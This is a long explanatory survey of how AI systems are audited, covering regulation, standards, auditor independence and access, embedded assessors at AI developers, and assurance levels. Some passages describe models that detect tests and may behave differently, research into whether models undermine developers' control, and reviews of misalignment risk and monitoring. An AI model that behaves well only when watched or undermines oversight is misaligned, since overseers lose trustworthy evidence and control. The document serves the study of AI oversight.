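The EU's AI Act is much closer to the process end. It lists certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, exam grading and some police work, and requires a conformity assessment before a company puts such a system on the market. In Verma and colleagues' summary, the developer must have a risk management system, controls on data, technical documentation, automatic logs, and adequate information for users. A system that conforms gets a signed declaration and a CE mark, the label also used on toys and electrical goods sold in Europe.

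The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, so the 2024 text alone may not show which duties already apply to a developer.

Under the procedure in that text, the developer of a hiring tool carries out the assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation to see whether the tool complies, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

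Verma and colleagues say that notified bodies, independent organisations that EU countries appoint, evaluate high-risk systems in fields from hiring to healthcare. For hiring tools, however, Article 43 of the Act provides only for the developer's own assessment. It requires a notified body for certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, when the developer has not fully applied the relevant European standards. High-risk AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing rules for those products, which often involve a notified body. A conformity assessment is not an audit if nobody separate from the engineers takes part.

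The procedure is partly about outcomes, because the Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the documentation has to include test results. But the assessor mostly sees outputs through records of the developer's own tests. When a notified body is involved and finds those tests unsatisfactory, it can run its own.

### Certification to a management standard

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, deals even less directly with results. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation controls its development or use of AI. The organisation decides which activities the system covers, assesses their risks and possible effects on people, chooses controls, and reviews whether they work. It must also carry out internal audits.

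Any organisation can follow the standard without telling anyone. One that wants a certificate hires an outside certifier. The certifier usually reads the documents first to see whether the organisation is ready, and later uses interviews and records to check whether staff do what the documents describe. Certificates for management systems normally last three years, with a shorter check each year.

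Because a certificate's value depends on who issues it, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. It supplements an older standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind.

If one company sold a hiring tool in both New York and Europe and also sought a certificate, three examinations would overlap very little:

| | Local Law 144 | AI Act (2024 text) | ISO/IEC 42001 |
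| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is responsible | The employer | The developer | The organisation that wants the certificate |
| Who examines | An independent auditor | The developer itself, for a hiring tool | An outside certifier |
| What they examine | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Quality management, documentation and development process | The management system |
| Main level | Output or outcome | Process, with records of outputs | Process |
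| What counts as failing | Nothing in the results | Not meeting the Act's requirements | Not meeting the standard's requirements |

The New York auditor might report a ratio of 0.6 without asking how the vendor chose its training data. The certifier might review those procedures and find them excellent, but not calculate any ratios.

### How each kind fails alone

A company can pass a process audit even though its AI system harms people. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two certified companies can tolerate very different error rates. Sound procedures can also miss problems. Twitter had tested its cropping software for bias before launch, and the team whose captions labelled mosques as churches had spent months looking for bias. An auditor who checked whether the two companies tested for bias would have found that they did. Mökander makes a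 similar point about food safety, where audits have reduced incidents but never eliminated the risk.

Test results have the opposite weakness, because what a system does under test may not carry over to use. The changed cut-off in the hiring example is a simple case. The problem is harder when the system can detect that it is being tested. The written reasoning of some language models includes statements that the model may be under test.

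A model that detects a test may still behave as it normally would, but an auditor who sees only good behaviour cannot tell whether that behaviour would continue in ordinary use. Repeating the test would not help much, since the model could detect it each time.

Evidence about process could help a little. An auditor might check whether the developer trained the model on material resembling the test, or whether anyone reviews logs of real use and has the authority to withdraw the model. This would give some idea of how soon the developer would notice if the model behaved badly, though it would not prove that the model behaves well.

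### The case for combining them

Mökander argues, mostly on practical grounds, that the two kinds of audit are compatible and that auditors should build narrow tests into broader procedures. Tests reveal faults that a review of procedures would miss, he says, the review can trace those faults to their source, and tools for both already exist. The obstacle he sees is that the researchers who develop these tools seldom talk to each other. The three-layer scheme for language models, with separate audits of company, model and product, is one attempt to connect the two kinds of audit. Some authors reserve the word "assurance" for the combination.

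*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) shows how this can work under Local Law 144. Because the law sets only a minimum, the paper sets out criteria in three parts: the impact ratios, the employer's or vendor's governance, and an assessment of risks. Its authors, who have published audit reports under the law, argue that mathematics alone is not enough to capture the effects of bias or prevent discrimination. A low ratio in such an audit would at least lead the auditor to ask who was responsible for noticing it.

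The law requires employers to publish only the summary with the ratios, so applicants may never see the other two parts. If the auditor gives a single verdict on all the parts, good governance could offset a bad ratio. Reporting the parts separately avoids this. A more basic problem is that, as Mökander acknowledged in 2023, researchers had barely tested claims about what audits achieve, whether favourable or critical. The studies of Local Law 144 have since provided mostly discouraging evidence about one results-based regime, but much of the trouble came from the law's scope, data and enforcement, and would have affected a combined audit too.

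An audit can also cover process and outputs but leave out outcomes. Mökander wants future audits to examine how systems affect users, societies and the environment over time. In hiring, measuring those effects requires knowing what would have happened without the tool. In the 2004 résumé experiment, white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding names, an impact ratio of 0.67 (1 / 1.5) for Black-sounding names. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 falls short of the benchmark but looks less unequal than the employers in the experiment.

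The comparison is rough because the experiment used equally good résumés, while an impact ratio compares real applicants, whose qualifications may differ. A proper test would compare similar vacancies with and without the tool. As *Null Compliance* points out, no law requires employers to disclose bias among human reviewers. An applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 for the tool therefore has no matching figure for human reviewers when deciding whether to ask for one.

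## Sorting audits by who conducts them and what access they have

The usual labels for auditors are meant to convey independence, access or both, and people often don't say which. An auditor can have one without the other. Applicants have less reason to trust an impact ratio of 0.95 for a hiring tool if the vendor's own staff report it than if a journalist calculated it. But the staff could see all of the vendor's data, while the journalist may have seen very little.

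### Parties, insiders and adversaries

The most common labels describe the auditor's relationship to the audit target. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a field scan by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, uses "first-party" for audits by a company's internal team, "second-party" for audits by contractors, and "third-party" for audits by people who have no contract with the target. Amazon conducted a first-party audit when it reviewed its hiring algorithm internally and found that it discriminated against women. Amazon abandoned the algorithm, and the story made headlines in 2018. ORCAA's audit of HireVue was a second-party audit. In a well-known third-party audit, the news organisation ProPublica examined a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

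Other authors divide auditors into internal and external, or audits into cooperative and adversarial. "Adversarial" usually means that the company doesn't help with the audit, so an adversarial audit need not be hostile.

Specialists disagree about how to apply these labels. Researchers Wilson and Mislove worked as contractors for pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants. They examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data, and published their methods and results in a peer-reviewed paper. When pymetrics advertised this as a "third-party audit", many researchers objected in an open letter, because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. The critics were right by the field scan's definition. But the field scan also describes New York City's Local Law 144 as requiring third-party audits, although the employer or vendor normally hires the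 auditor under that law.

### The Digital Services Act auditor

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act governs the yearly independent audits of the largest platforms and search engines. Among other things, the auditor checks whether the company has assessed and reduced the risks that its algorithms create. Panigutti and colleagues explain that the auditor's inside access must include testing environments and that the auditor may run its own tests. The audit ends in an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to report how it will act on the auditor's recommendations or to justify not following them.

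Birhane and colleagues define an internal auditor as anyone with a contractual relationship with the target, and give the Article 37 auditor as an example. Panigutti and colleagues, most of whom work for the European Commission's research centre, classify the same auditors as third parties. They use that term for any organisation that audits independently, whatever its access. Under the field scan's definition, Article 37 auditors would be second-party auditors because they work under contract.

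The table applies each definition to five kinds of auditor. Panigutti and colleagues need two columns because they treat independence and access separately.

| Auditor | Field scan | Birhane and colleagues | Panigutti and colleagues: party | Panigutti and colleagues: access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company's own review team | First-party | Internal | First-party | Internal |
| A consultancy that the company hires by choice | Second-party | Internal | Third-party, if independent | Usually internal |
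| A Digital Services Act auditor | Second-party | Internal | Third-party | Internal |
| A regulator that uses legal powers to inspect a company | Third-party | External | Third-party | Internal |
| An academic who uses sock puppets | Third-party | External | Third-party | External |

Each definition suits its authors' purpose. Birhane and colleagues want to know which audits lead to accountability, and a contract affects an auditor's goals. Auditors under contract typically aim to limit the company's liability and test its compliance, while those without one choose their targets based on the concerns of the people they serve. Panigutti and colleagues are writing a guide to methods, so they need to know what an auditor can access.

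Birhane and colleagues put an Article 37 auditor in the same class as a company's own employees, although the law restricts the auditor's other dealings with the company. Panigutti and colleagues avoid this, but by calling the auditor "third-party" they assume it is independent.

The conflict is sharpest for audits of frontier AI companies. Brundage and colleagues require a third party with inside access, but they note that developers typically grant such access through individually negotiated contracts. By the field scan's definition, an audit conducted under such a contract is not a third-party audit. An audit could meet both definitions only if the auditor got access without a contract, for example through a legal power to inspect.

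### The parts of independence

Independence is easier to judge when divided into four questions: who chooses the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, and who controls publication.

A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. A paid auditor who hopes for repeat business also has a reason not to upset the client. Even honest audit work can mislead the public if the company controls the scope and publication, because the company can steer the audit away from a weak product or withhold the report. HireVue, which had set the scope of ORCAA's audit, drew criticism for misrepresenting the results and for requiring readers to sign a non-disclosure agreement before seeing the report.

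Under the Digital Services Act, the platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't have sold the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it. The same auditor can't audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. The law sets the audit's scope. The platform must publish the report, though it may remove confidential information.

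Brundage and colleagues want similar protections for frontier AI: disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

### What auditors reported

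In their field scan a few years ago, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in AI auditing or closely related work. They interviewed ten leaders in the field and received 152 survey responses, mostly from the United States. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit. Of these, 12 identified as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party, and people could choose more than one role.

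No first-party auditor reported lacking necessary access to data or technical parts of the system, but 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors did, so a contract did not guarantee access. The difference between 58% and 50% means little because there were at most 16 second-party auditors. The 58% must therefore be 7 out of 12, and one different answer would have lowered it to 50%.

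Auditors who worked for the organization they audited were less likely to publish their results. Half of the third-party auditors said they always disclosed their results, while 30% of first- and second-party auditors could do so only about half the time or less. The survey asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, and only seven linked to any documentation and four to results. Several cited confidentiality agreements with clients as the reason.

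Independence and access don't give an auditor any power over the company. Most of the auditors (80%) had recommended changes that the company never made, and 65% said companies had not committed to fixing problems by a set time. Only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools, so two auditors with the same label might do quite different work.

When asked to name the best auditors in the field, respondents tended to name those who publish their work. The field scan takes this as a sign that publishing doesn't damage trust. But auditors who publish are also better known, and two of the scan's three authors were among those named.

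### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the usual terms for access. An auditor might, for example, want to know whether a hospital's chatbot recommends wrong drug doses.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send questions and read the answers. One wrong dose proves that the problem exists, but a run of correct answers proves much less. If the auditor sends *n* randomly chosen questions and sees no errors, the highest error rate *p* that is reasonably consistent with this result (at 95% confidence) comes from:

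(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If the chatbot answers 3,000 questions without an error, the auditor can say its error rate is probably below 0.1%. That holds only for questions like those in the test, and only if the chatbot behaves the same way with patients.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. The auditor might find that the model usually gives the right dose but assigns a 2% probability to a wrong one. If the chatbot picks its words according to those probabilities, about one patient in fifty who asks that question will get the wrong dose, an error that an auditor who asked only once would probably miss.

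White-box access means full access to the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers set during training. The auditor can trace how the model arrives at an answer, or train a copy further to see whether an ability is absent or only suppressed. This allows stronger conclusions about what the model could do, beyond what it did in a test. But researchers can't yet fully explain how large models work, so even an auditor with full access may miss something.

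Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and used the system: code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. Interviews with staff can provide similar information. This evidence can show whether the developer already knew about the wrong doses, or whether the auditor's test questions were in the training data. It also helps the auditor decide where to look for problems. But documents can be incomplete and staff can be mistaken, so auditors still need to test claims about the model's behaviour.

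The four types of access can't be ranked on a single scale. A certifier who audits a company against ISO/IEC 42001 usually has outside-the-box access but may never query a model, while anyone can have white-box access to a model with public weights without knowing how its developer trained it. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should always state what access they had, because readers can't interpret the result without knowing this. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues support this, since inside access mattered most when the developer gave dishonest answers.

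Access also depends on which model the auditor sees, and when. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, also warns, much as Brundage and colleagues do, that the released model may not reveal risks from internal models or weak procedures. It hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in the argument, but the break-in is a strong example.

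### The embedded assessors of 2026

An embedded assessor works inside a company but for another organisation. In September 2026, after the break-in, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it can't veto publication.

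OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with four assessors:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access.
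- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

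Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI shows how access can come with limits on publication. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the team can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

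Transluce has published its terms in enough detail to compare them with two other cases:

| | ProPublica's audit of the reoffending score | Digital Services Act audit | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor | ProPublica | The platform | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays | ProPublica | The platform | Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
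| Who sets the scope | ProPublica | The law | Both, but OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Who controls publication | ProPublica | The platform must publish, but can remove confidential information | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models must stay private |
| Access | Public records | Internal systems | Selected models, tests and records |

No single label could summarise these columns, because Transluce is more independent than a Digital Services Act auditor in who pays it but less independent in who sets the scope.

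It is also unclear which of the usual labels fits embedded assessors. They work under agreements with the companies, which makes them internal auditors under Birhane and colleagues' definition and second-party auditors under the field scan's. The companies prefer "third-party", which Anthropic's announcement uses and which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already applied to tests by experts the company invites. "Cooperative" fits all of them, but it doesn't distinguish them from a consultant who does whatever the client asks.

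Goodfire may not be an auditor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It could be very useful, but helping a developer debug its training is different from judging the developer against stated expectations.

### Must auditors give up independence for access?

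A company that grants access voluntarily can attach conditions or withdraw it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, although both had publicly promised editorial independence. The companies feared trade secrets would reach their rivals. One person told Reuters that the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. The fear is reasonable, but an evaluator who can work for only one company at a time becomes more dependent on it.

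*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that some METR staff are too close to people at AI companies to meet the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Its funding is more independent because it runs on donations, although AI companies have given it access to models and let it use them for free.

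METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives some evidence on whether access and independence trade off. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could query the model, read its raw written reasoning and see OpenAI's answers to some questions about safety. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about the results.

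METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, drew on much deeper access. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR had less access in June than in November, but in one respect it also had less freedom to publish. In June, OpenAI could withhold approval of the whole post, while in November, Anthropic could only remove non-public information from the report. Three assessments of different companies and questions can't establish a general rule, but they show that terms of publication can vary separately from depth of access.

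In November, METR kept control of its conclusions, but readers couldn't check most of the best evidence for them. Investors accept this from financial auditors, who seldom publish their working papers, partly because accounting has settled rules. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI safety has no such rules yet. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so two competent evaluators could look at the same evidence and disagree. That makes a redaction more harmful than it would be in accounting.

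A law can weaken the trade-off by giving auditors access that the company can't withdraw. Bank supervisors have this kind of power, and the Digital Services Act obliges platforms to cooperate with their auditors. Such a law would not remove the need for secrecy, since a published report could still help rivals or criminals, but someone outside the company could read the full version. By contrast, Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is separate from the engineers but still part of OpenAI's governance.

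## Sorting audits by how much assurance they give

Readers who know who audited a system and what the auditor could see still have to work out how far to trust the result. Accountants address this by classifying their work according to the criterion they apply and the confidence they express. Several authors have tried to bring this approach to AI.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers accountants' checks of things other than past financial results, such as a company's carbon emissions. In these checks, which the standard calls assurance engagements, the accountant gathers enough good evidence to express a conclusion meant to give people outside the company more confidence in a reported measurement or evaluation.

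For reasonable assurance, the accountant reduces the risk of wrongly approving the report to an acceptably low level, then states an opinion. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only whether they found anything suggesting a material misstatement (an error large enough to matter to readers). Limited assurance must still raise readers' confidence by a "clearly more than inconsequential" amount.

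The definitions contain no percentages, but a simplified calculation shows how the risk works:

risk of wrongly approving a report = chance that the report is materially wrong × chance that the accountant misses the error

Suppose one in five vendors of hiring tools publishes bias figures that are materially wrong. An auditor who misses a quarter of such errors has a 5% risk of approving a vendor's wrong figures, and one who misses a twentieth has a 1% risk. If half of all vendors publish wrong figures, the same work leaves risks of 12.5% and 2.5%. The level of assurance therefore can't be determined only from the hours an auditor worked or the documents they read.

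Accountants also do work that gives no assurance. In agreed-upon procedures, the accountant carries out specified checks and reports the findings, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions. For a vendor that publishes impact ratios, the three kinds of report might read like this:

| Kind of work | What the accountant might write |
| --- | --- |
| Reasonable assurance | In our opinion, the ratios are correct in all material respects. |
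| Limited assurance | Nothing came to our attention that suggests the ratios are materially wrong. |
| Agreed-upon procedures | We recalculated 20 ratios from the vendor's data, and 19 matched. |

The summaries that employers publish under New York City's Local Law 144 most resemble the last row, because nobody has to give an opinion on the result.

An applicant would not learn from any of these reports whether the tool is fair, because the level of assurance describes only how confident the auditor is that a statement is correct. A vendor that correctly reported an impact ratio as poor as 0.33 could get a favourable opinion with reasonable assurance, just as a company that correctly reports a loss can get one on its accounts.

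The IAASB also distinguishes engagements by who measures the subject. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the accountant, often the company, measures or evaluates the subject, and the accountant checks the result. In a direct engagement, the accountant measures or evaluates the subject.

### Accountants' terms in AI auditing

ForHumanity, a nonprofit that drafts audit rules for AI, argued in 2021 that people in AI ethics were misusing accounting terms. Its *Taxonomy*, which covers audit, assurance and assessment, distinguishes a casual "audit", which can be any close look at an algorithm's fairness, accountability and transparency, from "Audit" and "Assurance" in the established financial sense. ForHumanity warned that using the capitalised terms loosely created "harmful confusion" for the public and for the owners of algorithms.

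The complaint is fair when a company advertises a casual review as an audit, because the company benefits from the trust people place in accountants. It is less fair to researchers such as Sweeney, whose method came from a separate tradition of audit studies in the social sciences.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* turns the financial model into a procedure called a criterion audit, in which an independent outside auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The auditor first breaks each requirement into conditions that evidence can clearly confirm or refute. A system complies only if it meets every condition.

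The procedure has four steps:

1. **Scoping.** The auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the system works and what the company has already done, such as testing for bias.
2. **Documents.** The company submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor makes a preliminary judgement and can ask for more.
3. **Verification.** The auditor checks the evidence.
4. **Disclosure.** The public gets at least a restricted version of the results.

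The auditor can test the system directly or verify the company's own tests. This distinction is loosely based on the one accountants make between direct and attestation engagements. Direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. Verification is more efficient for a large audit of a company that has an internal audit team.

Under this framework, a criterion audit must use public criteria and auditors with standardised training and accreditation. It must also give a definite result, such as a pass or a fail, so that regulators and the public can act on it. These conditions exclude much of what others call auditing, including investigations by journalists without inside access and open-ended lists of a system's possible harms.

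But a pass doesn't by itself indicate how likely the auditor was to notice a failure, so the level of assurance is a separate facet from the criterion. Two auditors could apply identical criteria to the same hiring tool, one by reading the vendor's test report and the other by repeating every test. If both passed the tool, the pass from the auditor who repeated the tests would deserve more confidence.

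The accounting firm EY has a different classification, which covers the many forms of checking that AI laws and standards call for. According to Accounting Today's *The three ways to assess AI*, EY divides assessments into three types:

- **Governance assessments** ask whether a company has suitable policies, processes and staff to manage an AI system.
- **Conformity assessments** ask whether a system complies with a law, standard or other requirement.
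- **Performance assessments** measure qualities such as accuracy, reliability and non-discrimination, often with numbers.

EY admits that these types can overlap. For example, an assessment of a company's management system against ISO/IEC 42001 concerns both governance and conformity. The types overlap because "governance" and "performance" describe what the assessor examines, while "conformity" means that the assessor judges it against an outside requirement. None of the three labels indicates how confident the assessor is. EY chose the word "assessment" because the frameworks it compared use so many different terms.

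### Four levels for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed scale of confidence for AI. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At each higher level, auditors take less on trust and cover more of the company. The costs are loose estimates, and the last column gives the position as they saw it in January 2026:

| Level | Usual duration | Access to models | Estimated cost | When it would be feasible |
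| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2: moderate assurance | Months | Grey-box | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3: high assurance | Several years | White-box, for all models | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
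| AAL-4: very high assurance | Continuous | White-box, with inspection of hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit covers one system. The auditor queries it, reads the model's written reasoning, sees a little internal information about the system, and interviews key staff about who is responsible for what. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. Such an audit could reveal a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, or an obvious gap between a company's policies and its documents. It would miss abilities that only skilled testers can bring out, models the company didn't mention, and any deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this wouldn't be called an audit in some other fields.

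At AAL-2, auditors examine one or more systems and the company's wider practices, and base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, read records of its decisions, and interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. They also check that the model they tested is the one customers use. These checks can expose sloppy work or a company that reported only its best test results. The auditors still have to assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

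An AAL-3 audit covers everything the company does. Auditors follow major decisions as they happen and check records of computing use for undisclosed training runs. Someone other than the company pays them. They can detect most concealment, assuming that their monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent. A reader who thinks the company would cheat at any opportunity still shouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

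AAL-4 is meant to rule out any significant deception, even by a company with ample resources and a strong motive, though a completely new method of evasion could still succeed. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, examine logs that nobody can secretly alter, and destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. This level could be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

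Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. The table's dates for these two levels rest on the assumption that large investments would begin soon.

Each level combines the audit's target, access, and duration with the auditor's independence. A real audit may rank higher on some of these facets than on others. For example, an assessor who spends six weeks inside a company, with access to its decision records and staff, would have roughly the duration of an AAL-1 audit but some of the access of an AAL-2 audit.

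Auditors also disagree about which kinds of access matter most. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. If Chiodo is right, an auditor who moved up to AAL-2 would gain more from the extra interviews than from the extra documents.

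### Conflicting uses of "assurance"

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* uses "audit" only for technology-oriented work and distinguishes audits from assurance in three ways. Audits examine outcomes, while assurance also examines the processes behind them. Audits mostly take place after a system is in use, while assurance continues throughout its life. Audits look for problems, while assurance often includes working with people to fix them.

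The paper bases this partly on business accounting, where it says an audit checks a company's statements and assurance examines the processes that produced them. The IAASB instead classifies an audit of past financial statements as one kind of assurance engagement, and allows assurance about anything else to cover processes, results or both. Financial auditors also look at a company's internal controls, so the contrast between statements and processes is weak even in accounting.

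The conflict affects which work counts:

| Source | "Audit" | "Assurance" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IAASB | An engagement on past financial statements, which is one kind of assurance | Work that ends in a conclusion meant to raise outsiders' confidence |
| *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* | A technology-oriented audit | Process-oriented and technology-oriented audits together |
| Brundage and colleagues | A kind of assessment, which can cover a whole company | The confidence that an audit provides |
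| *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* | An independent evaluation against criteria, with a definite result | The reassurance that an audit gives outsiders |

An expert might spend a year helping a public agency improve an AI tool, review both the tool's results and the agency's procedures, and recommend changes. This work would largely fit the description of assurance in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. But if the expert never gives outsiders a conclusion, the IAASB would call it consulting, which its standard excludes. An auditor who helped design the improvements also has a reason to find that they work.

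The paper's own framework is more formal than this example, with an interview guide, a report template and a "maturity matrix" that rates each stage of a system's life against best practice. The researchers tried it on a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. Accountants' levels describe how much confidence a conclusion deserves, but the matrix rates how well the organisation and its system perform, so an assessor could give a system a high rating based on little evidence.

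Professional bodies want "assurance" to have a narrow meaning. Accounting Today reports that the American and Canadian accountants' associations use it for work in which a practitioner gathers sufficient evidence and gives a formal opinion or conclusion. They note that consultancies and internal audit teams may use the word without following the same professional standards. Their point is reasonable, though they also see AI assurance as a business opportunity for their members.

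### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In 2026 METR reviewed the safety argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), and the result is hard to place on either the accountants' scale or the AALs. The report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The report based its conclusion on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely.

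In October, METR's best guess, given by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, used the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

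Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the employee-like access that METR received later. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not redact anything, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback.

Anthropic assessed its own risk and METR checked the assessment, which resembles what accountants call an attestation engagement. But METR had no agreed standard for how much evidence should support a claim of low risk. Cotra argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks outside investigators should for now concentrate on producing evidence, as scientists do, instead of checking a company's claims one by one.

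METR's conclusion doesn't give assurance in the accountants' sense. Several serious problems came to METR's attention, so the conclusion is not limited assurance, and a best guess that relies on one document falls short of reasonable assurance. An accountant who can't get enough evidence has to qualify the conclusion or, if that isn't sufficient, decline to give one or withdraw. METR's approach is more useful to someone who needs to make a decision now.

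A single pass or fail would also have hidden METR's split judgment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but disagreed that the report had established this with confidence.

The review is at or just below the bottom of the AAL scale. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-1 auditor to query the model, but METR used only the report. However, they count an earlier METR review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), among the first AAL-1 audits. For that review, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other material. Three of Brundage's coauthors on the AAL proposal worked at METR, so they had some interest in how the proposal classified METR's work.

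Another METR evaluation fits AAL-1 better. In September, METR (2026) reported on how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR could query the model and read its reasoning for ten business days. It also received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, as Brundage and colleagues would expect at this level.

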